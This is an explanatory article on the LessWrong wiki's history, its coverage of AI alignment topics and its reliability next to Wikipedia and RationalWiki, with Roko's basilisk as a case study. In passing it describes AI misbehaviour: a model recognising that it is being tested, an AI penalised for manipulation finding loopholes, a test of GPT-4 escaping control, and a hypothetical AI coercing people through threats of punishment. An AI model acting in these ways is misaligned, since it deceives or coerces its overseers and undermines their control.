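# The LessWrong wiki as a reference: coverage, reliability and outside use

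## What is the LessWrong wiki, and what is it for?

The LessWrong wiki is a collection of reference pages, most of them about a single concept, written and edited by users of the website LessWrong. Its subjects include decision theory, probability, cognitive biases, the site's own jargon and the alignment of artificial intelligence (AI), which is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. LessWrong is a discussion forum, founded in 2009 around the writing of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, where people publish long essays and comment and vote on each other's. According to the history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, a full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit, in 2021.

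The wiki combines a companion site from 2009, a set of tag pages from 2020, and the articles of a separate explanation site, Arbital, which were added in February 2025. The three were written for different purposes, and much of the disagreement about what the wiki is for comes from that history.

### A glossary for newcomers

In early 2009 a user called ciphergoth set up the LessWrong Wiki on Wikia, a free wiki host. It ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. According to ciphergoth's *Rationalist wiki, redux*, another user, badger, had already tried a lighter program, TiddlyWiki, but soon found it inadequate.

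Within 15 hours the new site had more than 20 articles and five authors, and ciphergoth discussed its purpose in a post titled *What isn't the wiki for?*. Discussions on the forum assumed years of prior reading, so the main goal was a glossary to help newcomers follow them. New arguments belonged on the forum, where readers could vote and reply and each post clearly had one author. General knowledge belonged on Wikipedia. The wiki's article on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a being that predicts the player's choice, therefore contained only the local vocabulary (LessWrong users call the predictor "Omega") and links to the forum's own posts, since Wikipedia would carry neither.

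Some people who replied wanted the wiki to do more. Anna Salamon, a regular contributor, proposed that it also summarise what the community had worked out and list the problems still open. Ciphergoth doubted that such a list would lead to good articles. Another commenter had hoped for something like talk.origins, an archive about evolution and creationism that sets out claims, the arguments for and against them, and the evidence.

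The wiki took the form of a glossary. Under the LessWrong Wiki's *Help:Style Guide*, a typical article was short and had only a few references, and editors were to split any article that gathered too many posts. The guide adopted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the wiki should summarise concepts and link to posts, with original content only where many people could produce a text more easily on the wiki than in a threaded discussion. Readers would move back and forth between the two sites. The LessWrong Wiki's *Help:User Guide* cautioned editors against lengthening the summaries, since longer ones might only get readers lost.

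### Tags, and the import of 2020

The second layer began as a system of tags, which are labels that users attach to posts. Each tag has its own page. In April 2020, according to *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, anyone could apply an existing tag but only moderators could create one. By July the LessWrong team, the staff who build and moderate the site, had opened tag creation to all users and was asking for volunteers to tag all of the forum's existing posts.

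Team member Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby, gave the reason in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*. He argued that intellectual progress depends on conversations that last for years, but a forum directs attention to whatever people posted that week. His example was anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. Users had written 81 posts on it over 11 years, but none in the previous four months, so a newcomer had little chance of finding them. Volunteers responded quickly, and by late August they had tagged all of the roughly 4,700 posts with at least 25 points of karma, the site's measure of readers' votes.

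The team then turned to the old MediaWiki site, which it wanted to shut down. Ruby, in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, listed 573 pages and the route each one took in September 2020:

| Route | Pages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Became a new tag | 76 | Superintelligence; Recursive Self-Improvement |
| Merged with an existing tag | 111 | Orthogonality Thesis; Instrumental Convergence |
| Became a wiki-only page | 386 | Artificial General Intelligence; Utility Indifference |

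A tag page is a wiki page that users can attach to posts, and it lists those posts below its text. A wiki-only page looks similar, but users cannot attach it to posts, so it has no such list. Two-thirds of the old wiki's pages became wiki-only. Ruby's reasons for making a page wiki-only were that its concept was too minor, that it overlapped heavily with an existing tag, or that the page was not about a concept in the usual sense. Overlap mattered because someone labelling a post should not have to choose among three to five nearly identical tags. It seemed better to keep one tag for each cluster of ideas and have its page link to the related pages.

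The team's rule was to keep all substantive content, "even if it is a strange fit for the new wiki", so the imported pages include a chat log from April 2009, a page called "Frustrated Lesswrong Guy" and chapter-by-chapter trigger warnings for a work of fan fiction. The clean-up took volunteers and staff dozens of hours and finished in November, according to *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates*. The rule saved much of the community's history, but it also means that a page's existence is weak evidence that anyone in 2020 thought it useful to a new reader. Some of the 573 pages have since been deleted or merged.

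### The Arbital articles

Arbital's builders envisioned it as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, after its writers had published a substantial body of work on alignment and mathematics. By early 2025, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, to move the public pages and many of the site's features to LessWrong. In its announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team estimated that Yudkowsky alone had written roughly 250,000 words of the material, mostly on subjects related to alignment.

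These pages differ in kind from the 2009 glossary. Many are long and argue for a position, and some read as one person's essay. The team accordingly set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to the best of them, especially those in a single author's voice, while inviting anyone to fill in incomplete pages and stubs. (A stub is a page with little or no explanatory text; it was also the grade that every tag started with under a scheme the team began to phase out in September 2020.)

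The wiki imported several features from Arbital along with the text. One is the lens, an alternative version of a page that readers open through a tab beside the main one. Another is the redlink, a red link to a page that nobody has written yet, which Arbital's writers used to signal that a concept still needed an explanation. Editors can now write their own summaries for the preview that pops up when a reader hovers over a link. Users can now create wiki-only pages, which previously only the team could do, and "like" pages, which determines their order on the Concepts page, the wiki's main index. Some features, such as Arbital's guided reading paths and lists of prerequisites, work only on the imported articles, and writers cannot add them to new pages.

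The lens, the most ambitious of these ideas, lets someone write a new version of an article while leaving the old one intact. One participant in the discussion under the announcement argued that every wiki has to decide which edits to accept, and that the usual way of deciding discourages experts. Someone who rewrites a weak Wikipedia article may find that the previous author, attached to the old text, pushes to restore it. On LessWrong, the same person can write a lens and see whether readers come to prefer it. The participant also hoped that lenses would preserve individual authorship, since wikis often feel "written by a committee". Others found the word "lens" obscure and suggested "version" or "perspective". One recalled that Arbital had also used lenses for a different purpose, to explain a topic to different audiences, such as machine-learning programmers and decision theorists.

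Some earlier wikis also had room for personal writing, but their history is discouraging. *Multiuser Wiki*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes older wikis such as Ward's Wiki, where a page might hold careful exposition, pasted excerpts or conversations between editors. The approach worked to some extent, but those wikis stayed small and the style has almost died out. The comparison is loose, because lenses keep competing texts separate instead of combining them on one page.

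### What a reader finds on a tag page

LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* (2025), for example, is the page about the wiki's own features. After its last edit, on 15 February 2025, its only explanatory text was a sentence saying that the tag covers posts about LessWrong's wiki and tagging features. The page also listed 30 posts below that sentence, each with its author, date, score, number of comments and approximate reading time. The oldest post was from March 2009 and the newest from August 2023.

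Under the rules in the *Tagging FAQ*, the list is ordered by default by users' votes on how relevant the tag is to each post, rather than by date. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and a post keeps the tag as long as its votes sum to a positive number. In this case the top entry was a short, enthusiastic post from July 2020 called "PSA: Tagging is Awesome", and a 2012 proposal for a scholarly wiki on AI risk was much further down.

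Buttons near the title lead to the editor and the page's history. On the AI Alignment Forum, a linked site that carries the same wiki pages, the history view of the same entry, *Wiki/Tagging* (2025), shows numbered revisions mixed with a record of each time someone attached the tag to a post. At the bottom is a discussion space, which was empty on this page. Its purpose is not always obvious. A reader who wanted to dispute an imported Arbital article's argument about instrumental goals clicked the comment button and saw a prompt to "discuss the wikitag" and propose changes to it. Someone conceded in reply that the wording put too much emphasis on proposing changes.

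The text of this page contains almost no information about how LessWrong's wiki works. But the page does include a list of 30 posts, including the team's FAQ and most of its announcements, that would take a long time to assemble by hand.

### Why tags and articles share one system

LessWrong calls a wiki page combined with a tag a wikitag. Ruby (2025), in *What's a Wikitag?*, gave the example of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky helped to develop. Readers who want an explanation of the theory would probably also want the posts about it, and vice versa, so one page provides both. A checkbox turns off tagging for pages that would make poor tags. "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI" is one such page, because it is closer to a jointly owned post than to the name of a concept. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities across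 many domains.) At least one other site, the EA Wiki, has copied the design. Its *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* credits LessWrong with "a clever innovation", but praise from people who run a similar site is little evidence of whether readers like it.

In July 2025, skunnavakkam asked in *skunnavakkam's Shortform* how useful an alignment wiki would be, adding that there did not seem to be one. Someone pointed to the Arbital import. Skunnavakkam replied that the LessWrong wiki did not work as a Wikipedia-like resource, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, asked what would make it more like one.

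In the replies, Garrett Baker found it strange to put the tags, the wiki and the Arbital articles in one place. He wrote that most tags were stubs and so not worth linking to, and that some, such as the tag for meetups, would probably never make good encyclopedia articles. Said Achmiz called a system in which tag pages and wiki pages are the same thing "bizarre and counterintuitive", though he didn't object to a tag page also being a wiki page. When Habryka pointed out that only some wiki pages are tags, Achmiz said this confused him more. Skunnavakkam objected that a reader who clicks on a tag gets a set of LessWrong posts and has to read through them, which is not how other encyclopedias work. Skunnavakkam preferred the model of the Chess Programming Wiki, a technical reference on chess software.

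Habryka defended the basic design by arguing that LessWrong is full of long, personal essays, and that for most concepts the best reference is the essay that introduced the idea. A wiki page should therefore lead readers to that essay. He argued that restating the essays in the wiki would waste effort and give whoever edited the page more authority than their contribution warranted. The team had considered working the best essays into the body of each page by hand, but early user testing showed that this took too much labour. A list of posts that users vote on takes less work. He also thought that tagging helps a young wiki reach critical mass, because attaching a label is much easier than writing an article. He admitted that he was unhappy with many details of the implementation, but he stood by the design.

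This is a good argument for putting links to essays on every page, but a weaker one for keeping the explanation above them short. A page can have both links and a full explanation, and the better Arbital articles show that a wiki page can explain a concept well by itself. The argument also applies less where no single essay introduced the idea, or where the original essay is long or out of date. On the meetups tag, Habryka replied that Wikipedia also has many pages about its own workings and users. But Wikipedia keeps those in separate sections with their own prefixes, so someone looking for an article rarely lands on one.

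Mixing tags with wiki entries also causes a practical problem on the Concepts page. A commenter on the Arbital announcement observed that "Rationality Quotes", a tag with 136 posts, was hard to find there because nobody had liked it. The person who replied had done much of the early liking and had not thought the page worth promoting. The commenter was judging the page as a collection of posts, while the person who replied was judging whether it was worth reading as an entry.

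The argument in the July thread came from a similar difference. Habryka was defending an index to essays, where a page needs an accurate definition and a sensible choice of what to read next. One sentence above 30 well-ordered links can be enough. The same page would fail in the self-contained encyclopedia Skunnavakkam wanted, where readers can understand a concept and the main disagreements about it without opening anything else.

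How good the wiki is depends largely on whether it is judged as a guide to further reading or as a source of full explanations. Tag pages suit the first standard, while the Arbital articles, which were written to explain things in full, are better candidates for the second. The 386 wiki-only pages from the old site are the most awkward case, because contributors were told to keep them brief and send readers elsewhere, yet the pages have no voted list of posts and rely on links that editors added by hand.

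## How complete and up to date are its pages on AI alignment?

The LessWrong team once tried to grade its own pages, using a scheme introduced in July 2020. An A-Class tag had a lively explanation of a valuable topic, many first-rate posts, advice on what to read and links to outside resources. A B-Class tag had a good explanation and good posts, but not the reading advice or outside links. A C-Class tag had a basic description and five to ten decent posts, and anything below that was a Stub. Moderators could also mark a tag as Flagged if it duplicated another or covered a topic that might not suit the site, such as the 2020 election.

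These grades can't show how good the pages are. Every tag started as a Stub, only moderators could change a grade, and when the team published the scheme it had not yet graded most tags. A Stub could therefore be an empty page or a good one that no moderator had looked at. The scheme graded a tag's posts along with its text. A tag with very strong posts could reach C-Class before it had a good description, and a tag could drop back to Stub if users attached too many loosely related posts. None of the criteria mentioned accuracy or balance.

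The grades seem to have disappeared from the pages. The original design put them among the icons under a tag's title, but the October 2025 copy of LessWrong's *AI Risk* page shows only the editors' names and the date of the last edit there. The word "stub" is still used, but as a placeholder on pages with no text. In March 2025, for example, the AI Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* page contained only the sentence "This page is a stub" and a list of posts.

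### Stubs and Arbital articles

In the July 2025 thread started by skunnavakkam, Garrett Baker complained that most tags were stubs. Oliver Habryka replied that this is true of any wiki that has not yet matured. Habryka also thought that base rates explained much of the problem, since many people start wikis and very few of those become a field's standard reference.

Baker was not persuaded. He thought Wikipedia succeeded because of network and founder effects, so its ability to succeed despite many poor pages didn't make it a good model for a smaller wiki. He preferred a few well-developed articles to many useless ones. In his experience of the LessWrong wiki, to a very good approximation, "every article that wasn't imported from arbital sucks". When he wanted to link to an explanation of a concept, he ignored the tags and searched for a post. If there was no good post, he was sure there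 would be no good tag either.

Nine years earlier, in May 2016, a user called Rmoehn made a similar complaint about the old wiki's page on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Rmoehn knew roughly what the thesis was, but thought that a reader could not make sense of it from the wiki page alone, and proposed sending people to Arbital's version instead. The comment is still on LessWrong's discussion page for the topic, and the topic's main text is now the Arbital article.

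The LessWrong team also thinks highly of the Arbital material. It picked about twenty of the articles for a reading list, based on its own taste and the reactions of paid test readers. It called the pages, which date from 2015 to 2017, "excellent resources" despite their age.

### One sentence above 1,232 posts

The risks of AI are among the most central topics on the forum, but the *AI Risk* page explains them in only one sentence: "AI Risk is analysis of the risks associated with building powerful AI systems." Below it are links to five related pages: AI, the orthogonality thesis, complexity of value, Goodhart's law and the paperclip maximiser. The text was last edited on 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was unchanged in LessWrong's copy from December 2025. A newcomer would not learn from it which risks people have in mind, how they might come about, or who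 disputes them.

The list of posts is much more useful. It had 1,232 entries in October 2025, including a March 2023 post about a test of whether GPT-4 could escape human control and a May 2024 post on the voluntary commitments announced at the AI summit in Seoul. Users kept adding posts for at least two years after the last edit to the text.

But new posts do not necessarily reach the top. The first post listed was Scott Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ", from 2016. The page showed 15 posts before a reader had to load more, and the newest was from December 2023. Someone who reads from the top will get a good sense of what users were arguing about around 2022, but will have to scroll a long way for anything later.

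Under the 2020 criteria, this page could have earned a C for its posts alone. It is a serviceable index of essays but has almost no content as an encyclopedia entry.

### Nine pages compared

*AI Risk* is an extreme case, so it helps to compare it with other pages on well-known topics. The AI Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* and LessWrong's *Corrigibility*, which covers designing AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, are both Arbital articles. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, also a conceptual page, covers trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal.

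The remaining five pages cover more empirical or political subjects. *Interpretability (ML & AI)* is about understanding the inner workings of AI systems, and *RLHF* is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *AI Evaluations* covers tests of what models can and will do. *Scalable Oversight* covers the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and *AI Governance* covers policy and law.

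These nine pages are a deliberate selection rather than a random sample, so they can't show what share of the wiki's pages are stubs. Lengths in the table are approximate and exclude lists of links. If a copy is undated, the newest post or edit on it gives its earliest possible date.

| Page | Date of copy | Last edit to text | Length in words | Newest work named in the running text | Objections in the text |
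|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk | Dec 2025 | 2 Nov 2022 | 13 | None | None |
| Orthogonality Thesis | About Oct 2025 | 20 Feb 2025 | 3,900 | Research "as of early 2017" | Several, with replies |
| Corrigibility | Mar 2026 or later | 23 Mar 2025 | 1,500 | None with a date | To proposed solutions only |
| Mesa-Optimization | May 2026 or later | 19 Mar 2023 | 190 | Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper | None |
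| Interpretability | Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2025 | 140 | None | None |
| RLHF | Feb 2026 or later | 2 Oct 2024 | 33 | None | None |
| AI Evaluations | May 2026 or later | 1 Aug 2023 | 140 | Two posts from March 2023 | One limitation of behavioural tests |
| Scalable Oversight | Apr 2026 or later | 17 Apr 2026 | 80 | None | None |
| AI Governance | Nov 2025 | 8 Feb 2025 | 44 | None | None |

On length, Baker was right. The two Arbital articles are the only ones of the nine with more than 200 words of explanation.

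The pages are not always finished, though. The section of *Corrigibility* on utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI neutral about whether anyone presses its off switch, opens with a note to the author, "explain utility indifference". Three other sections include remarks that they belong on a page about limited AI. The article is still the wiki's best explanation of corrigibility. It explains why two obvious solutions, making the AI uncertain about its goals and penalising it for manipulation, would probably both fail. An AI penalised for manipulation, for instance, would have a reason to look for ways of getting the same result that don't technically count as manipulation.

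### What an edit date hides

The edit dates make some pages look more current than they are. *Orthogonality Thesis* and *Corrigibility* were both edited in 2025, but most of their content dates from the Arbital years. Some edits changed nothing of substance. A user on LessWrong's orthogonality discussion page noticed that imported articles did not appear in the tag search until somebody edited them, and that adding a space at the end of a paragraph seemed to be enough. The last edit to *AI Governance* came from an account called "lesswrong-internal", so it may also have been technical.

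An article's age matters more for some subjects than for others. Most of *Orthogonality Thesis* is about which kinds of mind are possible, and those arguments have not gone out of date. But one argument depends on research that was still in progress, on "tiling agents", which are designs for an AI that can modify itself while keeping its goals. As of early 2017, the latest designs needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the propositions they considered. These designs worked for any goal, so the article argues that critics need to explain why a practical version should be possible only for an AI that values all sapient life. It adds that more efficient designs might soon make that position harder to defend. A reader in 2026 cannot find out from the article whether anyone produced them.

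The *Corrigibility* page is more out of date. The posts attached to it include Elliott Thornley's 2024 proposal to solve the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences, Max Harms's 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only target, and Harms's November 2025 post on serious flaws in that proposal. The page's text covers none of this work.

The *Interpretability* page shows the gap most clearly. Its text, including the misspelling "subfieds", did not change between January 2025 and November 2026. It mentions the search for circuits in neural networks but not sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Yet many of the attached posts have sparse autoencoders in their titles. The posts continue to August 2026, and one from July 2026, on a "global workspace" in language models, had already reached tenth place among them.

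Even so, the list is not a good substitute for an introduction. In the same copy of LessWrong's page, the top post was a one-minute update to an interim research report from April 2023. Neel Nanda's "Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary", which sounds much more useful to a newcomer, was about sixty places further down. Habryka's case for short pages depends on the list leading readers to the best essay, but the votes had not ranked these posts that way.

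According to a note on LessWrong's *AI Evaluations* page, GPT-4 wrote the first version of the text from three forum posts, the latest from March 2023. The note warns that errors may remain despite a human review and asks readers to correct them. The note was still there in a copy of the page from May 2026 or later. By then the posts attached to the page included at least six from 2025 and 2026 on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it), but the text was last edited too early to cover any of them.

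The *Scalable Oversight* page, by contrast, has improved since March 2025, when it had no text. By December, a user called niplav had defined the term in LessWrong's copy as an approach in which AI systems supervise each other. In April 2026 Lukas Finnveden gave it a broader definition, as the problem of reliably supervising AI outputs even when the AI is smarter than people. The page is only about 80 words long, but it names the main techniques and a newcomer could understand it. This is how Habryka expects a young wiki to develop. But *AI Risk*, which has far more posts and probably more readers, did not develop in the same way.

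### Older concepts and newer research

The wiki seems stronger on older conceptual topics than on experiments and policy, and its history explains part of that. Ruby's 2020 list of pages from the old wiki includes the orthogonality thesis, mesa-optimization, instrumental convergence and many entries on decision theory. It has one policy entry, "Regulation and AI Risk", but none for interpretability, RLHF, AI evaluations, scalable oversight or AI governance, so most of the newer subjects had no old text to build on. Writing on Arbital had largely stopped by 2017, the year OpenAI published the work on human preferences that now appears among the posts on RLHF.

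Two other pages fit the pattern. *Optimization*, last edited in September 2020, gives a technical definition and works through natural selection as an example. *AI Benchmarking* had no explanatory text, although users had attached posts from as late as May 2025.

Among the nine pages, however, the difference comes almost entirely from Arbital. Without its two articles, the longest conceptual page is *Mesa-Optimization* at 190 words, not far ahead of *Interpretability* and *AI Evaluations* at about 140 each. *AI Risk*, an old topic, has the shortest text of all. The best predictor of a full explanation is whether an Arbital author wrote it. Age also doesn't explain why the newer pages stayed short, because users have been able to edit tag pages since 2020.

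Of the subjects compared here, policy has the thinnest coverage. In LessWrong's copy from November 2025, *AI Governance* is three sentences long. They define the field, describe technical alignment as necessary but not sufficient, and list some relevant disciplines. They mention no law, treaty, regulator or company policy.

### Where readers find objections

On most of the short pages, criticism appears only in the attached posts. The RLHF page gives a neutral one-sentence definition, while the posts below it include "Compendium of problems with RLHF" and one from September 2024 that calls the method the worst possible thing to do about alignment. Users disagreed about the definition's wording on the discussion page. One thought it uncontroversial to call RLHF an alignment technique. Another replied that people would agree much less about what that meant than about what "machine learning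 technique" meant, and the page now uses the latter phrase.

Leaving criticism to the posts lets critics make their case in full, but readers have to find those posts. In October 2025, the first 15 posts shown on the *AI Risk* page included Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" but not Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which had one of the higher scores among the attached posts. In LessWrong's December copy, Grace's post was 40th, and Quintin Pope's objections to Yudkowsky's views were a few places lower. A reader who saw only the first 15 posts could easily conclude that the forum's disagreements are mainly about how bad the problem is.

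*Mesa-Optimization* is more of a problem because its text makes a contested prediction. According to the page, a model that has become an optimizer "will not typically be trying to do the exact same thing" as its developers want. The text doesn't mention any disagreement, even though the attached posts include "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" and "Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search".

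*Orthogonality Thesis* is much better. It includes replies to philosophers who define intelligence as including reasonable goals, and to those who hold that knowing what is right must motivate any mind. It ends with a short section on the doubt of Christiano, who gave significant probability to the idea that only some goals, perhaps not human-friendly ones, can remain stable in powerful AI systems.

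The discussion page suggests that this summary is too brief. There, a commenter whom others address as Paul, evidently Christiano, called 99% confidence in the strong form of the thesis far too high and complained that the article offered no arguments against it. He went on to describe several ways in which it might fail:

- Systems that simply want to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage over systems with other goals.
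- An AI might have to spend a constant share of its resources on redirecting processes that naturally optimise its sensory input.
- Complex goals might cost more to pursue than simple ones, if an agent's goals have to shape even the small details of its behaviour.

He argued more broadly that nobody understood the subject well enough to be so confident. The article's section on his doubt gives only one example of how the thesis might fail, and that example is similar to the second of these.

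Another sceptic on the same page thought that people could switch between two versions of the thesis without noticing. The thesis is true by definition and not much use if "goals" means whatever goals a powerful mind can have, but useful and probably false if it means any goal we can currently imagine. Someone replied that the article's early arguments are only meant to loosen readers' intuitions, and that the later ones, on stable goals and tiling agents, provide more of the support for the thesis. This exchange would help anyone judging the thesis, but readers have to open the discussion page to see it.

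Some objections had their own articles on Arbital. One entry on LessWrong's reading list concerns the argument that an AI that values resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that wants them only to make paperclips. This argument is close to Christiano's point about influence. According to the entry's summary, the article is a reply to the argument, so even there readers don't get the objection from the critics themselves.

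The old wiki had also put some dissent on separate pages. In Ruby's 2020 list, "Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement" became a tag, which users could attach to posts. Two other pages became wiki-only, so users could not attach them. These were "AGI Skepticism" and the page on the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

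## Can its pages be trusted and cited, and who cites them?

LessWrong does not seem to require the editors of its wiki to cite published sources or to cover each side of a dispute. Readers have to judge whether to trust a page by other signs, such as who wrote it and how many users liked it. Wikipedia and RationalWiki, a wiki that mostly criticises pseudoscience, take different approaches. All three have a long article on the same episode in LessWrong's history, so readers can compare the results.

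### Rules, viewpoints and names

Wikipedia relies on rules about sources. Editors should base an article on published work, preferably by people who had no part in the events, and give each view the weight that those sources give it. A topic can't have an article unless it has enough independent coverage to count as notable. Editors with a financial or other connection to a subject have a conflict of interest, and should normally suggest changes instead of making them. In principle, readers can check any statement against the source beside it without knowing anything about the editor. But an article can't be much better than the published work on its subject, which is a limitation for a young research field.

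RationalWiki began in 2007, after several people gave up trying to correct Conservapedia, a conservative encyclopedia. Its contributors write from an openly sceptical, secular and progressive viewpoint, often as satire. They cite sources but don't aim for neutrality. Readers who know the viewpoint can allow for it, but they will find it harder to allow for what the writers left out. Articles can also be deleted for legal reasons. In April 2025 the foundation that runs the site settled a defamation suit by agreeing to delete its articles about the plaintiffs.

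LessWrong relies more on people than on rules to keep its wiki accurate. A page's history shows which accounts changed it, and other users can correct their edits. On the Alignment Forum, the history of the page on Roko's basilisk (discussed below) includes a passage with "proofs" that an imaginary AI is already torturing its opponents, on the grounds that worrying about it is a kind of torture. The passage is not in LessWrong's copy from July 2026, so someone apparently removed it. This kind of checking works when knowledgeable people read the page, so it does little for pages that nobody has touched in years.

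The sites also differ in what people may discuss. A Wikipedia talk page is for discussing an article's text, so people shouldn't use the one for perfect numbers to speculate about whether an odd perfect number exists. LessWrong allows arguments about the subject itself. For example, its discussion page for the orthogonality thesis includes a case against the thesis, evidently by Paul Christiano. Wikipedia's editors could include the same objections only if they had a published source for them.

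### What a like measures

The wiki's most visible sign of quality is the number of likes on a page. Before 2025, users could vote on individual revisions, which the LessWrong team intended as a reward for good editing. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, this "didn't quite work out", and it would not have helped readers judge the whole page anyway. Readers now like the page itself, and each like counts as much as that user's strong vote. The Concepts page ranks a page with several lenses by its most popular lens, so a page that scores 30 but has a lens that scores 50 can appear above a page that scores 40.

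These scores are weak evidence of accuracy. A team member wrote under the announcement that they and a colleague, Ben Pace, had gone through the pages together and supplied much of the score so far. They also thought users could reasonably like a page for its text, its attached posts or the importance of its concept. When the new Concepts page opened, a topic could therefore rank high just because two staff members thought it deserved attention. Other readers may have added many likes since.

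Likes aren't anonymous, so who liked a page can be more informative than how many people did. If several interpretability researchers like a page on interpretability, that is a good sign. But a newcomer probably won't recognise their names.

### Roko's basilisk on three wikis

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a powerful and benevolent AI that might exist in the future. Such an AI could save people who now die every day, so it would want people in the past to have worked harder to create it safely. It might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risks from AI but did not give everything they could to reduce them. People who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more. The threat could only influence someone who had thought about it, so reading the argument seemed to put the reader in danger. The argument became known as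 Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

A threat like this normally makes no sense, because punishing people later can't change what they have already done. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how agents can cooperate when each knows how the other makes decisions. Two such agents can cooperate without communicating, even if they live at different times, because each can treat their decisions as linked. Roko reasoned that the later agent could use the same link to blackmail the earlier one.

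There are several strong objections. If people believed the threat, the AI would gain just as much without carrying it out. No human knows nearly enough about a future AI to predict its decisions in the necessary detail. People who make a policy of ignoring such blackmail give the AI no reason to attempt it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the topic on LessWrong for about five years, which drew far more attention to it. The three wikis agree on these events. They differ in what else they include, as a comparison of LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* and Wikipedia's article shows:

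| Subject | LessWrong (10 July 2026) | RationalWiki (March 2021) | Wikipedia (20 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's proposed escape, using a lottery ticket | No | Explained | Only in the post's title |
| Yudkowsky's later reasons for the ban | Quoted at length | In small part | Summarised |
| Yudkowsky's comment that the post had harmed readers | No | Quoted | No |
| Roko's regret at having met these ideas | No | Quoted | Quoted |
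| Survey of users' anxiety | No | Yes | No |
| The Zizians, a splinter group that press reports link to several killings | No | No | Yes |

LessWrong's page is the best of the three on decision theory. It works through an example with two agents, Alice and Bob, and explains why a standard agent could not make the threat work. Wikipedia's article is vaguer, and describes the cooperating agents as deciding "independently", although the argument depends on their decisions being linked. Only RationalWiki's article explains Roko's suggested solution, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly promise to donate the winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the buyer will win in at least one branch, and the promise might count as doing enough.

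All three have to address whether LessWrong's users believed the argument. According to LessWrong's page, they broadly rejected it, and outside critics assumed otherwise because of the ban. The page blames RationalWiki in particular, and quotes an anonymous contributor who wrote in an early edit there that LessWrong's users "really do believe that". It adds that RationalWiki's editors mistook Roko's post for an argument for Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when it was a criticism of them.

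Both complaints were out of date by March 2021. By then, RationalWiki's article stated that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true, though RationalWiki accused them of advocating almost all of its premises. RationalWiki also explained that Roko had wanted to point out a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's proposal. In July 2026, the description of RationalWiki's article on LessWrong's page was at least five years out of date.

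RationalWiki's article includes some evidence that LessWrong's page lacks. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 142 people (8.8%) reported having felt anxiety about the basilisk. Another 189 (11.8%) had felt it but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) had not felt any. RationalWiki's editors pointed out that respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not apply to users in general. The survey also measured anxiety rather than belief, and an argument can upset people without convincing them. Still, LessWrong's page should mention the survey alongside its claim that outside sources had offered no evidence, apart from the ban itself, that users took the basilisk seriously.

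RationalWiki's other evidence is harder to check. Its editors reported getting private emails from distressed LessWrong readers, which is why they wrote the article. They also wrote that people at Yudkowsky's research institute were discussing something like the basilisk before Roko's post, but they gave no reference beside that sentence. The article has 96 references, compared with 34 in Wikipedia's, but many are to forum comments, screenshots and tweets.

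The most revealing difference is in how the two sites quote Yudkowsky, because each omits remarks in a way that makes its own side look better. Both quote parts of the angry comment in which he called Roko an idiot. RationalWiki's excerpt stops before he gives his reasons for the ban, which included sparing people nightmares, and before he doubts that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to be at risk. LessWrong's page includes those passages but omits a second comment, in which he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

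### When a site is a source on itself

Wikipedia's editors cite LessWrong's basilisk page twelve times in their article, and the wiki's "History of Less Wrong" page twice. Wikipedia's rules allow editors to use an organisation's own pages for facts about itself, within limits, and many of these citations are reasonable. LessWrong is a good source for what Roko wrote, what Yudkowsky replied and how long the ban lasted. It is also a good source for how Yudkowsky explains his decision, but not for whether that explanation is complete.

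The page is most believable on facts that embarrass LessWrong, because people rarely invent such things about themselves. It reproduces Yudkowsky shouting in capital letters, and includes the admission that the ban spread the idea and left outsiders with little reliable information. It is much weaker evidence on whether the ban was sensible, how upset users were, or whether critics were fair. LessWrong's users have a stake in those questions, so careful readers would want someone else's account as well.

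Wikipedia's article does not always keep the two kinds of claim apart. Its introduction says that reports of panicked users were later dismissed as exaggerated or unimportant, but doesn't say who dismissed them. It cites LessWrong's page, a Reddit comment by Yudkowsky and a Vice article, so two of the three sources come from the side accused of causing the panic.

### Should researchers write for Wikipedia instead?

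Some LessWrong users think the effort would do more good on Wikipedia. *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform* argues that a typical Wikipedia article gets more views in a day than most users' forum posts get in a lifetime. It gives no figures for this comparison, and someone replied that the work would need considerable care.

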